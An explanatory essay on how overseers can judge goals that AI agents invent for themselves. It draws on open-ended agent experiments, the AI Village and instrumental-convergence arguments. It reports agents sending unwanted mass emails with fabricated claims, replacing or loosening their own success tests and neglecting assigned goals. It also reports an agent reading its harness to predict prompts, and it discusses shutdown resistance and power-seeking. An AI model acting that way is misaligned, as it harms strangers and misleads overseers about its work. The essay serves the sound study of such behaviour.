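# Overseeing goals that AI agents invent for themselves

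## What does it mean for an AI agent to invent a goal?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, repeatedly observing its surroundings, acting and checking the result. Usually a person supplies the goal, for example by asking for a bug fix or writing a scoring function. But researchers have also built agents that set their own goals. They first did this so that robots and simulated creatures could learn many skills without a teacher listing them all. More recently, they have let a language model (a system that learns to predict text) write its own next task. These agents sometimes set goals their builders never had in mind. The agent's overseer, meaning the person, group or trusted system that may approve, reject or stop what it does, then has to judge the goal as well as the work towards it.

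Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact representation of what the agent aims at, and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which takes the state of the world and returns a measure of progress. For a robot arm that pushes a block around a table, z_g might be the coordinates of a target point, and R_g might return 1 when the block is within two centimetres of that point and 0 otherwise.

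A goal includes a target and a test for whether the target has been met, and the test matters as much as the target. Two cleaning robots could both have the target "tidy the desk", but one's test passes when the surface is bare and the other's passes when the papers are in a neat pile. Only the first robot could pass its test by throwing the papers away. An overseer who reads only "tidy the desk" can't tell whether the papers are at risk.

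An agent adopts a subgoal because it helps with another goal, and pursues a final goal for its own sake. The same words can express either. For example, "reach the top of the hill" is a final goal for a walker and a subgoal for someone who wants a phone signal.

### Subgoals, chosen goals and invented goals

An agent with an assigned task sets subgoals all the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked the company's model, Claude, to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Reproducing the crash was a subgoal that the engineer did not have to specify, but could still have judged by whether it helped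 to stop the crashes.

Other agents have no assigned task and choose from a goal space, the set of goals they can represent. For a simulated robot in a maze, the goal space could be every position it could stand in. The robot picks a position z_g, and the designers' rule R_g determines whether it has arrived. R_g returns 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε and 0 otherwise, where s is the state of the world, φ extracts the robot's position from s, D measures distance, and ε is the distance within which the robot counts as having arrived. The designers may not know which position the robot will try next, but they know every position it could try and can check them all before they switch it on.

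An invented goal is one that the agent set itself and that the designers neither wrote down nor foresaw. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. One agent built a monument it named the "Cathedral", surrounded it with eight cubes it called "sentinels", and set out to hop from cube to cube around the whole circle without touching the ground. The island's code contains no sentinels and awards no points for hopping, so the agent supplied both the target, a full circuit, and the test, zero ground contact. Another agent spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes, then lost the ring over the edge of the world and built a heart as a memorial to it.

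Colas and colleagues use the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learn by pursuing them. Such an agent may have to learn how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to pick, and how to tell when it has reached one. The simplest autotelic agents learn only which goal to pick, and their designers fix the rest. On a generous reading, even Agent57 qualifies. This game-playing system chooses a number at the start of each training episode that sets the balance between curiosity and score. That number is technically a self-generated goal, but it is no cause for concern. As an agent learns to do more of these four tasks itself, its designers can say less in advance about what it will aim at.

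Language models make it hard to distinguish choosing a goal from inventing one. Sentences already served as goals before large language models became dominant in the field. Colas and colleagues collect examples such as "grow any blue object" and "sort objects by size", where a program or a trained classifier judged whether the agent had complied. An agent built on a large language model can adopt any sentence it can write. Formally, its designers have given it a goal space that contains nearly everything, and any goal it adopts is a choice from that space. This is true but trivial, because the space is too large for anyone to review. A vocabulary of a thousand words already allows 10^30 strings of ten words, and although most of those are gibberish, nobody can read through the rest. Whether a goal counts as invented therefore depends on what people had thought of beforehand, and that is a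 matter of degree.

The goal-achievement function also changes. A distance formula can measure whether an agent has reached a position in a maze, but there is no such formula for "make something meaningful", and the model that wrote that goal often also judges whether it has been achieved.

### The loop

A goal-setting agent works in a cycle:

1. It proposes one or more goals, given what it can observe and what it remembers.
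2. It selects one to pursue.
3. It pursues the goal by acting in its environment.
4. It assesses the result against the goal-achievement function.
5. It stores what happened in an archive, which may hold past goals, skills or finished products.
6. It proposes again, now with a fuller archive to draw on.

The archive also influences which goal an agent invents next. One of the island agents drew a new figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. Each time it started up, it checked its list of earlier figures for a missing shape and drew that, such as an anchor and later a sailboat to go with it.

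In the learning systems that Colas and colleagues describe, an agent can also judge an attempt against a goal chosen afterwards. Suppose the robot arm tries to push a block to point A but leaves it at point B. Under a technique called hindsight relabelling, the agent treats the attempt as a success at the goal "put the block at B" and learns from it. After each round, the agent may update its skill at reaching goals, its way of representing them, and its goal-achievement function, which tests whether a goal has been met. The test for a goal may therefore change after an overseer has approved it.

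Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a simple version of this loop. They took Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, and placed it in a standard framework that alternates between reasoning, running code and reading the output. They added a first step in which the model writes its own task. If a user has made a request, the model may refine, change or replace it; otherwise, the model must propose a task itself. The agent could list, read and write files. One file served as its long-term memory across runs, while a buffer of recent messages emptied after each run. Its instructions were to be curious, explore its surroundings and record its progress.

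The agent reliably followed long, detailed instructions, such as finding a task in one file, solving it and writing the answer to another. When the researchers asked it what the user's next question would be, it located the program running the session, found the list of questions inside and read off the right one. It failed on vague requests, sometimes because it gave up early. It also never connected the source code it had read with itself.

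The agent was worse at choosing tasks than at solving them. In repeated unsupervised runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for testing perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, where such exercises are common, which is plausible, though they did not test it. When the agent forgot to record a finished task, it proposed the same one again. Its tasks varied most when the notes combined task, action and outcome. A user could steer its choices by asking for novelty, but only briefly, because the agent did not save the advice.

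These are observations of one small model, without success rates, and they become outdated quickly. A year later, the thirteen agents in the main island experiment, all running Claude Opus 4.7, had no step that told them to generate a task. They received the word "Begin", an automatic prompt to continue whenever they stopped, and a file that described them as curious and easily bored. Their goals look nothing like programming exercises. The two experiments used different models, worlds and instructions, so comparing them cannot show which of these changed the goals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) takes from philosophy the idea that an agent's own goal is one that is "up to" the agent. The overseer has to deal with a goal of this kind whether or not it is really the agent's own in that sense.

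### What the overseer has to judge

The password generator seems like a harmless goal, because the program just prints random strings.

Pursuing the goal "write a password generator" can lead to actions and effects that its wording doesn't mention. The agent has to test the program, and it might save some sample passwords in its memory file. A colleague might find the tool and start using it, and if the passwords are less random than they look, the colleague's accounts are open to attack.

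The goal's effects also depend on the agent's other goals. Suppose the agent later decides to summarise every file in its directory and post the summary on a shared page. That goal would pass inspection too, but an agent pursuing both goals would publish the passwords.

Evaluability is how accurately an overseer can judge a goal with the knowledge, time and help available. It is high for a password generator, since any programmer could work through the possibilities in a few minutes. It falls as the goal becomes stranger, its effects reach further and the list of other goals grows.

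Checking an agent's work against a known goal is different from overseeing a goal the agent invented. At each model release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Because people chose the measure beforehand, someone who cannot follow the rewritten code can still check how fast it runs. Agents sometimes satisfy the letter of such a test while missing its purpose, but people can at least compare the result with that purpose.

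When an agent invents its own goal, a pass shows an overseer only that the agent did what it set out to do, by its own account. One island agent celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then went back over the record, found that the cycles had been too quick for genuine catches, cancelled the result and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues count this as a sign that the agent pursued the activity for its own sake. The agent also changed its own pass mark, which matters to an overseer because nothing in the set-up would have stopped it from lowering the mark instead of raising it.

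Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to measure these agents. If the goals are fixed in advance, an experimenter can hold some back and count how often the agent reaches them. Colas and colleagues point out that a self-directed agent's possible behaviours may soon exceed what the experimenter can survey, and that a set of held-back goals is biased towards what the experimenter already thought relevant. Such a set will, almost by definition, miss the goals the agent invents.

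For many uses, designers should build agents whose goals they can foresee, but people often want these systems to surprise them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that open-ended systems, which keep producing things that an observer could not have predicted but can learn from, often have no well-defined objective for a person to adjust. They add that people may lose the ability to give informed guidance as the products grow more complex. Theirs is a position paper, but the island provides a small example. Six of the thirteen agents in the main experiment discovered that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the simulator's designers did not know was possible. An overseer who had relied on the designers to say how high a block could go would have been wrong.

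### Why the problem is practical now

AI laboratories are handing over research work in stages, and choosing goals is among the last tasks they hand over. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI may not be aiming for full automation. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported that the company now speaks of a "tandem" of people and machines.

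Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in a project where its agents worked on an open safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. On this evidence, the agents were setting many subgoals under a goal that people had given them.

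How long that will last is unclear. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a session off course and had models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's move 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The models did much worse on a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher's move had been strong, beating it only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's staff, working with these models, already produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck.

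## What goals do AI agents set when the choice is left to them?

The most direct way to find out is to give an agent no task and record what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six leading models of the time, running each three times for ten cycles. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note to itself, and the program immediately started it again with that note and its earlier messages. The agent could store and search memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly but could not start a conversation. It could not run code or change anything outside its own memory.

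Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set up a project and worked on it from cycle to cycle. In four, it investigated its own thinking with hypotheses and experiments, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on its own thinking | Philosophy about its own nature |
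|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the o3 agents decided to build a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as its first topic. Ants find short routes by laying a scent, or pheromone, that other ants follow and that evaporates over time. Programmers imitate this in ant colony optimisation, where simulated ants mark good routes through a network. While listing the ways such algorithms fail, the agent proposed what it called a new idea, a negative pheromone that marks routes to avoid. Its formula divides by 1 + τ^γ, where τ is the amount of negative pheromone on a route and γ sets how sharply the penalty grows. An unmarked route has τ = 0, so the divisor is 1 and there is no penalty.

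The agent then analysed a network with only two routes to see when the algorithm would settle and when it would oscillate. By the seventh cycle it was describing negative pheromone as a soft shield against hazardous actions. It planned a test in a simple grid world and wrote a Python program for it, but could not run the program. It spent the last cycle tracing the code instead, predicted that the shielded ants would fail much less often, and found four bugs. One was a possible division by zero, an error it had earlier praised its formula for avoiding. The prediction remains untested. Still, an overseer who knew the field could have followed every step and seen that the project was harmless.

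A Gemini run would have been harder to assess. The agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first. It decided that consulting itself first was in its nature and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery. For the next round, it predicted only that its first action would use its memory rather than contact someone. This made its test easier to pass after a failure, whereas the juggling agent on the island had made its test stricter after a false success.

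Szeider plausibly attributes the differences between models to their training, but two features of the experiment could have made the models look more consistent than they are. All six ran at low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next words almost every time, so three runs from the same starting text would probably resemble one another. The operator also had some influence. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator about eight messages per run, and o3 sent fewer than one. When the operator told one Opus agent that people are mortal, the agent reorganised its whole theory around finitude.

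Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, found even less variety. Ou gave two coding agents a clean computer, told them only to decide for themselves what to do, and restarted the experiment from scratch several times. Each time, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list app. Ou interprets these choices as samples of what training had made most likely. Nachkov and colleagues similarly explained the calculators and palindrome checkers that their smaller model produced. Ou doesn't report the number of restarts, so the finding is anecdotal.

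If habits are this strong, an overseer could learn a good deal about a model's likely goals by running it a few dozen times. But those runs might not predict its goals under different instructions. When Ou asked Claude to spend about 80% of its effort consolidating its work and 20% exploring, it stopped adding shallow features and moved into increasingly advanced mathematics.

### Agents that set no goal

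In the largest test, the models were mostly inactive. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, built four folders of working records on a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each folder contained problems that a careful employee could spot and resolve, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. They then gave ten models prompts such as "Do what you want." and up to 50 turns.

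In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts, the agents opened the records 97% of the time but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80% of runs, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, never produced anything, while the Swiss model Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, though much of what it wrote was boilerplate. When the prompt was to summarize the files, 86% of runs produced something.

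Both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4. It found a theme in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only about a third of its open-ended runs in the other experiment. Part of the gap comes from how the studies classified runs. An agent that spent fifty turns reflecting on its own nature without writing a file would count as doing philosophy in Szeider's study and as idle in the other. The instructions also differed, since Szeider's told the agent that it had to choose proactively what to explore.

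Some of the inactive agents may have been waiting for instructions from a person. In 32% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but Kozachek and Srivastava had given it no way to ask for one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could ask. They had memory and tools, and they mostly requested detailed instructions from their operators even when told to act autonomously, although a faulty scheduler may have kept some of them from doing more.

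I don't expect this passivity to last. Most of the ten models were small, and several were more than a year old when the results appeared. On the island, Cloos and colleagues used a language model to score three Claude models for signs of play, including inventing their own rules and challenges. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and older. Even the Opus agents sometimes rested, answering each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop.

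An agent that takes more initiative also gives its overseer more to check. In a further test, Kozachek and Srivastava asked the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, far more often than any other model. It was also the only model whose files contradicted the records, which happened in 35% of its runs.

### Agents with computers and internet access

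The AI Village gives agents much more to work with. AI Digest, a research project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it since April 2025. Most agents have their own computer, internet access and an email account, and they share a group chat. The staff usually assign a goal, such as raising money for charity, but every few weeks they let each agent choose its own. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. Claude models write the weekly public summaries, which carry a notice that they might contain inaccuracies, so the details below are less reliable than the staff's own messages, which appear in full.

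AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) lists what the agents did in October 2025 after a staff member named Adam told them to pursue anything they liked, except creating documents or spreadsheets and reporting supposed bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of generative art (pictures drawn by a program). o3 tried to build a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to automate a news service and compiled a digest by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 began by surveying online learning platforms, then wrote an AI governance framework and a history of the village, which apparently broke the rule against documents.

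The agents were again free to choose their own goals in the second week of December. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponded with people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the village's activity. Two Gemini models spent the start of the week cataloguing faults in their computers in an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". They also defined a "Friction Coefficient".

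On the second day Adam wrote to the two models that the vast majority of unexpected behaviour came from the agents' own wrong inputs, and that the two of them were especially prone to misreading their mistakes. One replied that its whole atlas rested on misinterpretations and that it had to change course immediately. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", which included the law "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

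Adam's message ended the atlas, but it didn't end the habit of documenting supposed bugs. AI Digest's timeline shows agents spending most of a free week in August 2025 on supposed platform bugs, then abandoning a debate tournament in September to document more of them. Adam ruled the subject out in October, but AI Digest reports that in February 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro was again writing up its difficulties, this time as a case study in "the Friction Coefficient". In its review of 2025, AI Village suggests that one reason is that Gemini had logged repeated errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick was a bug too. The village has only one copy of each model, so nobody can say whether a fresh copy would develop the same habit.

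After watching these agents for many hours, Adam could tell that the December catalogue of faults was mostly mistaken. Some faults were real. In February, Gemini 3 Pro found that two other agents' GitHub accounts were invisible to anyone who had not logged in. A reviewer who saw only the proposal to "document the faults in the system" would probably have approved it, because the goal looks harmless and even helpful.

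In the February week, the agents worked largely on the village's own past. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a digital time capsule, an operations handbook and an interactive timeline that grew from 55 events to 487. The staff's opening message may have prompted some of this, because it announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recounted its 293 days of service. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which joined that week, wrote 52 essays on the problems of groups of AI agents. According to both machine-written accounts of the week, it wrote all 52 in a single day, but in both accounts 24 of them were already finished before that day. By the agent's own account, nobody had read the whole series, and it wrote the final essay to synthesise work it mostly hadn't read itself.

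A staff message in AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) shows that some agents had another free-choice period in the spring. But agents in the village also set their own goals outside these periods. AI Village reports that GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets.

### Are these goals the agents' own?

In mid-2026, OpenAI agents taking a test formed aims their developers had not intended, with consequences for Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and tools. The incident renewed a dispute over whether AI agents have goals of their own.

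One critic, writing in Social Europe, argues that AI agents don't set their own goals. The critic defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and a simple test for it is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents in the incident kept working on their assignments even when these were impossible to complete as instructed, whereas the critic thinks a real agent would have questioned them and pursued its own goals. People also follow absurd orders, but the critic replies that they have to overcome something to do so, such as a judgement or a value, while these systems have nothing to overcome.

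A few of the agents refused to take part, giving ethical reasons. The critic attributes this to statistical variation, since copies of the same model refused in some runs and joined in others. I think this is the weakest step in the critic's argument. If refusal is the test of agency, some of the agents passed it, and inconsistency alone doesn't show that they had no reasons, because people are inconsistent too. But the variation does make such refusals an unreliable safeguard.

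The Indian Express reports a more limited claim by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see little evidence so far that the agents have persistent goals of their own. They point out that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks and that people could intervene. The researcher Eryk Salvaggio adds that words such as "scheming" can imply intentions that the behaviour does not establish.

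Runs without a task test the critic's claim better than the incident does, because those agents had no assigned goal to serve. An agent that invents a pheromone algorithm unasked has originated a goal in the ordinary sense of the word. The critic could answer that the goal came from training on human text, as Szeider also supposes. Whether that disqualifies it is a philosophical question. Whether a goal persists is easier to observe, and the village evidence on this is mixed. One Gemini agent dropped its atlas after a single message, which suggests little attachment to it, but the same kind of project kept reappearing over half a year despite repeated requests to stop.

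An overseer faces the same difficulty on either view. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent decides to remove every patient who has missed two phone calls. This subgoal serves only the assigned goal, but no one foresaw it. The overseer still has to work out who would be harmed, just as they would if the agent had come up with the idea without being given a task.

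Where a goal came from matters more when the overseer decides what to do about it. Withdrawing the assignment should remove the agent's reason for a subgoal, but it gives the agent no reason to abandon a final goal. The critic also argues that people must answer for AI systems because these systems can't originate goals, but people can be responsible without that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor hold companies responsible for harm their agents cause, even when the companies did not intend it.

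### Few runs, low stakes and leading prompts

Most of these findings rest on very few runs. Szeider ran each model three times, and a fourth Opus run might have produced a project. The village agents read each other's messages and copy each other's ideas, so when ten of them build archives in the same week, their choices are not independent. Only Kozachek and Srivastava have large samples, and they warn that the rates for individual models shift with the wording of the prompt and even between repeated runs.

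The stakes were also low. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session, but they had little reason or opportunity to do so in ten cycles with a notebook. Agents in the village can at least bother strangers, and some people took their unsolicited thank-you emails for spam. None of these experiments shows what an agent would aim at if it controlled a budget or a laboratory.

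The prompts also steered the agents towards certain themes. Szeider's prompt told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles and that its final words in each cycle were a private note to itself. A person given that description might well start to wonder what they were. The island agents' file described them as curious and easily bored, which came close to telling them to keep finding new things to do.

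## How can anyone judge whether an unfamiliar goal is harmless?

People can fail to judge an unfamiliar goal in two ways. They may not foresee what an agent will do to reach it, or they may foresee this and still not know whether to object, because they have no settled standard for goals of that kind. The AI Village had a small, well-documented failure of the first kind in December 2025, with a goal that hardly anyone would have questioned.

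### Acts of kindness

On 22 December, the village's staff asked its ten agents to do random acts of kindness, in a message that AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes in full. The agents were to do as many acts as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people, and to try different ideas instead of all choosing the same one. An act would count only if the agent had confirmation that the person appreciated it.

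According to the machine-written account on the same page, the agents divided up the work within minutes. Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs in public software projects, Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank members of the AI community, and Claude Opus 4.5 would thank the maintainers of free software. On the first day, Opus sent eleven emails and Haiku sent twenty-four. The total number of acts reached 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. Recipients included Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The account includes only one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

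Another email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the village's own records. Opus found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email. Over the next six minutes it typed six paragraphs of praise into Gmail, sent them, checked that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59, and recorded the act as complete. It then started looking for its next recipient.

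Pike responded publicly with fury and obscenities. The web developer Dan Abramov told Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people is not kind, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." In the machine-written account, Opus reads van Rossum's reply about eighteen minutes before the time Willison's log gives for Opus's message to him, so the account's timing is unreliable.

On 26 December, the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. About half an hour later, the staff also ruled out comments and code contributions on GitHub, which the agents had begun preparing as a replacement for email. The agents stopped and instead wrote a field guide to "consent-centric kindness" and built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked for permission to launch the form but had not received it by the end of the day.

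Willison objected less to the agents' mistakes than to the decision to let them email strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the village, replied that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently and that the staff should probably have changed the instructions sooner. He also admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the staff would have predicted. AI Village reports that during two earlier goals Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, mostly containing fabricated claims, although only dozens reached anyone. So the staff knew the agents resorted to mass email but still misjudged how people would react to a friendly message.

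People wrote this goal, but the agents invented an interpretation of it. According to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, they took it to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

Both the target and the test changed along the way. The target, acts of kindness, left open who would receive them, what they would be and how many were too many. The agents also replaced the staff's test, which was whether the recipient confirmed that the act was welcome. By that test, the emails had achieved almost nothing. Opus instead marked an act complete once the email appeared in its Sent folder. GPT-5.2 even put "no reply needed" in the subject line of a thank-you note to The Carpentries, an educational charity, which was polite but gave up the confirmation that the goal required.

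A reviewer who saw only the goal would have approved it. The plan to thank software maintainers by email would probably have passed too, given what Binksmith said about the reaction. People objected only to details, such as being emailed by a machine, the number of messages and how the agents got addresses. A person asked to be kind would normally decide such details from a sense of what strangers welcome. The agents apparently had that knowledge too, since they wrote a sensible guide to consent within hours of being told to stop, but they hadn't applied it to what they were doing.

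### Harmless goals and harmful subgoals

The thank-you emails were a poor way to be kind. With a more capable agent, an overseer also has to worry about harmful steps that would help achieve the goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still cause harm, using the example of a robot built to play chess. Omohundro explains why in a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that values only chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could no longer play. It also has a reason to acquire more energy and computing power, which would help it play better, and no reason to avoid hurting people in the process unless its designers supplied one.

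The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, and it might still have a use for the world's computers despite its trivial goal.

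How far an agent's subgoals extend depends on the scope of its final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the familiar example of a robot that cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. The robot has a reason to survive, but only until the coffee arrives, whereas broader goals give agents reasons to pursue larger subgoals for longer. An overseer can therefore consider scope when judging whether an unfamiliar goal is harmless. For example, "draw a sailboat today" gives an agent much less to protect than "make sure that someone is always drawing sailboats".

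Bostrom's convergent subgoals include keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to work towards a goal tomorrow if it still has that goal. Bostrom notes that this applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent drops subgoals whenever it learns of better ones. The timing of oversight therefore matters for an agent that invents its own final goals, because once it has adopted a goal, it may have a new reason to resist if overseers reject that goal.

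Critics reply that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Having power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently disempower humanity.

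Something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Agents usually have several goals, and some of these limit what they will do for the others.

Pursuing power also has drawbacks. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Assuming that an agent's desires are chosen at random, Gallow finds modest tendencies towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and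 having more choices later, but no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources.

Simple mathematics supports part of the thesis that AI agents will pursue power by default. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that moves between positions. From each position, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A utility function u scores the outcomes, and the value of a position t is u(t) = max u(l), taken over every lottery l available from t. Enlarging a set can't lower its maximum, so a position that offers everything another does and more is at least as good for every possible u.

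But in most choices, neither position includes all of the other's options. If one position allows only outcomes a and b and another allows only c and d, someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal cannot predict which position it will prefer. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. It becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance at nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything has almost all the options that any other position would offer.

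The overseer of an invented goal is in a better position than this model assumes, because they can at least read the goal. They can ask whether this goal, in this situation, gives the agent a use for money, computers or time, and whether the agent's other values would restrain it. The answers will often be reassuring. The convergence argument is a reason to ask even when the goal sounds silly, but it doesn't show that the agent will do anything harmful.

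Thorstad also doubts that future agents will pursue their instructions as crudely as the chess robot. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This is some evidence that language models understand the limits people take for granted, but weak evidence about how they will act. The kindness agents understood consent well enough to write a guide to it, yet they had still sent a few hundred unwanted emails. Those emails are not evidence for a catastrophe either, since they had nothing to do with seeking power.

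### Judging a goal by what it serves

An overseer who could foresee everything the agent would do would still have to decide whether to allow it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume used two killings to show the difference between not knowing the facts and judging them. Oedipus did not know that Laius was his father when he killed him, and better information could have stopped him, whereas Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother. *Concerning Moral Sentiment* argues that once all the facts are known, reason has nothing more to contribute, and any approval or blame must come from feeling. One can reject Hume's view of feeling and still accept that complete information may leave a judgement to make.

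Suppose an agent runs an online school and has devised a visual notation for expressing ideas. It adopts the final goal of getting as many pupils as possible to think in this notation. The school's governors have a perfectly accurate forecast of the effects. The pupils will stay healthy, and their exam results will not change. They will love the notation, use it with each other for almost everything, and gradually lose interest in novels and songs.

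The governors might begin by asking what the notation is for. This usually works for subgoals. Hume describes a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful. An observer can check each of these answers, for example by finding out whether exercise keeps people healthy. But the man can't say why he hates pain. Hume argues that the chain of reasons has to end in something desirable on its own account.

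The agent wants pupils to think in the notation as an end in itself. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige, 2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends are neither rational nor irrational. A governor who accepts this can check whether the lessons spread the notation efficiently but has no grounds for calling the goal good or bad. Judging a goal by the purpose it serves is also unreliable for subgoals, because a harmful step can serve a good purpose, as when an agent shortens a hospital's waiting list by removing patients.

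In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper thinks the theory that rationality consists only in pursuing one's ends efficiently is seriously mistaken. Piper gives the example of a person whose final end is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. The theory counts this person as rational by default, as long as they howl efficiently, and Piper takes that as a sign that it is missing something. An overseer who used the same theory to vet an AI agent's goals would make a similar mistake by treating the absence of an objection as approval.

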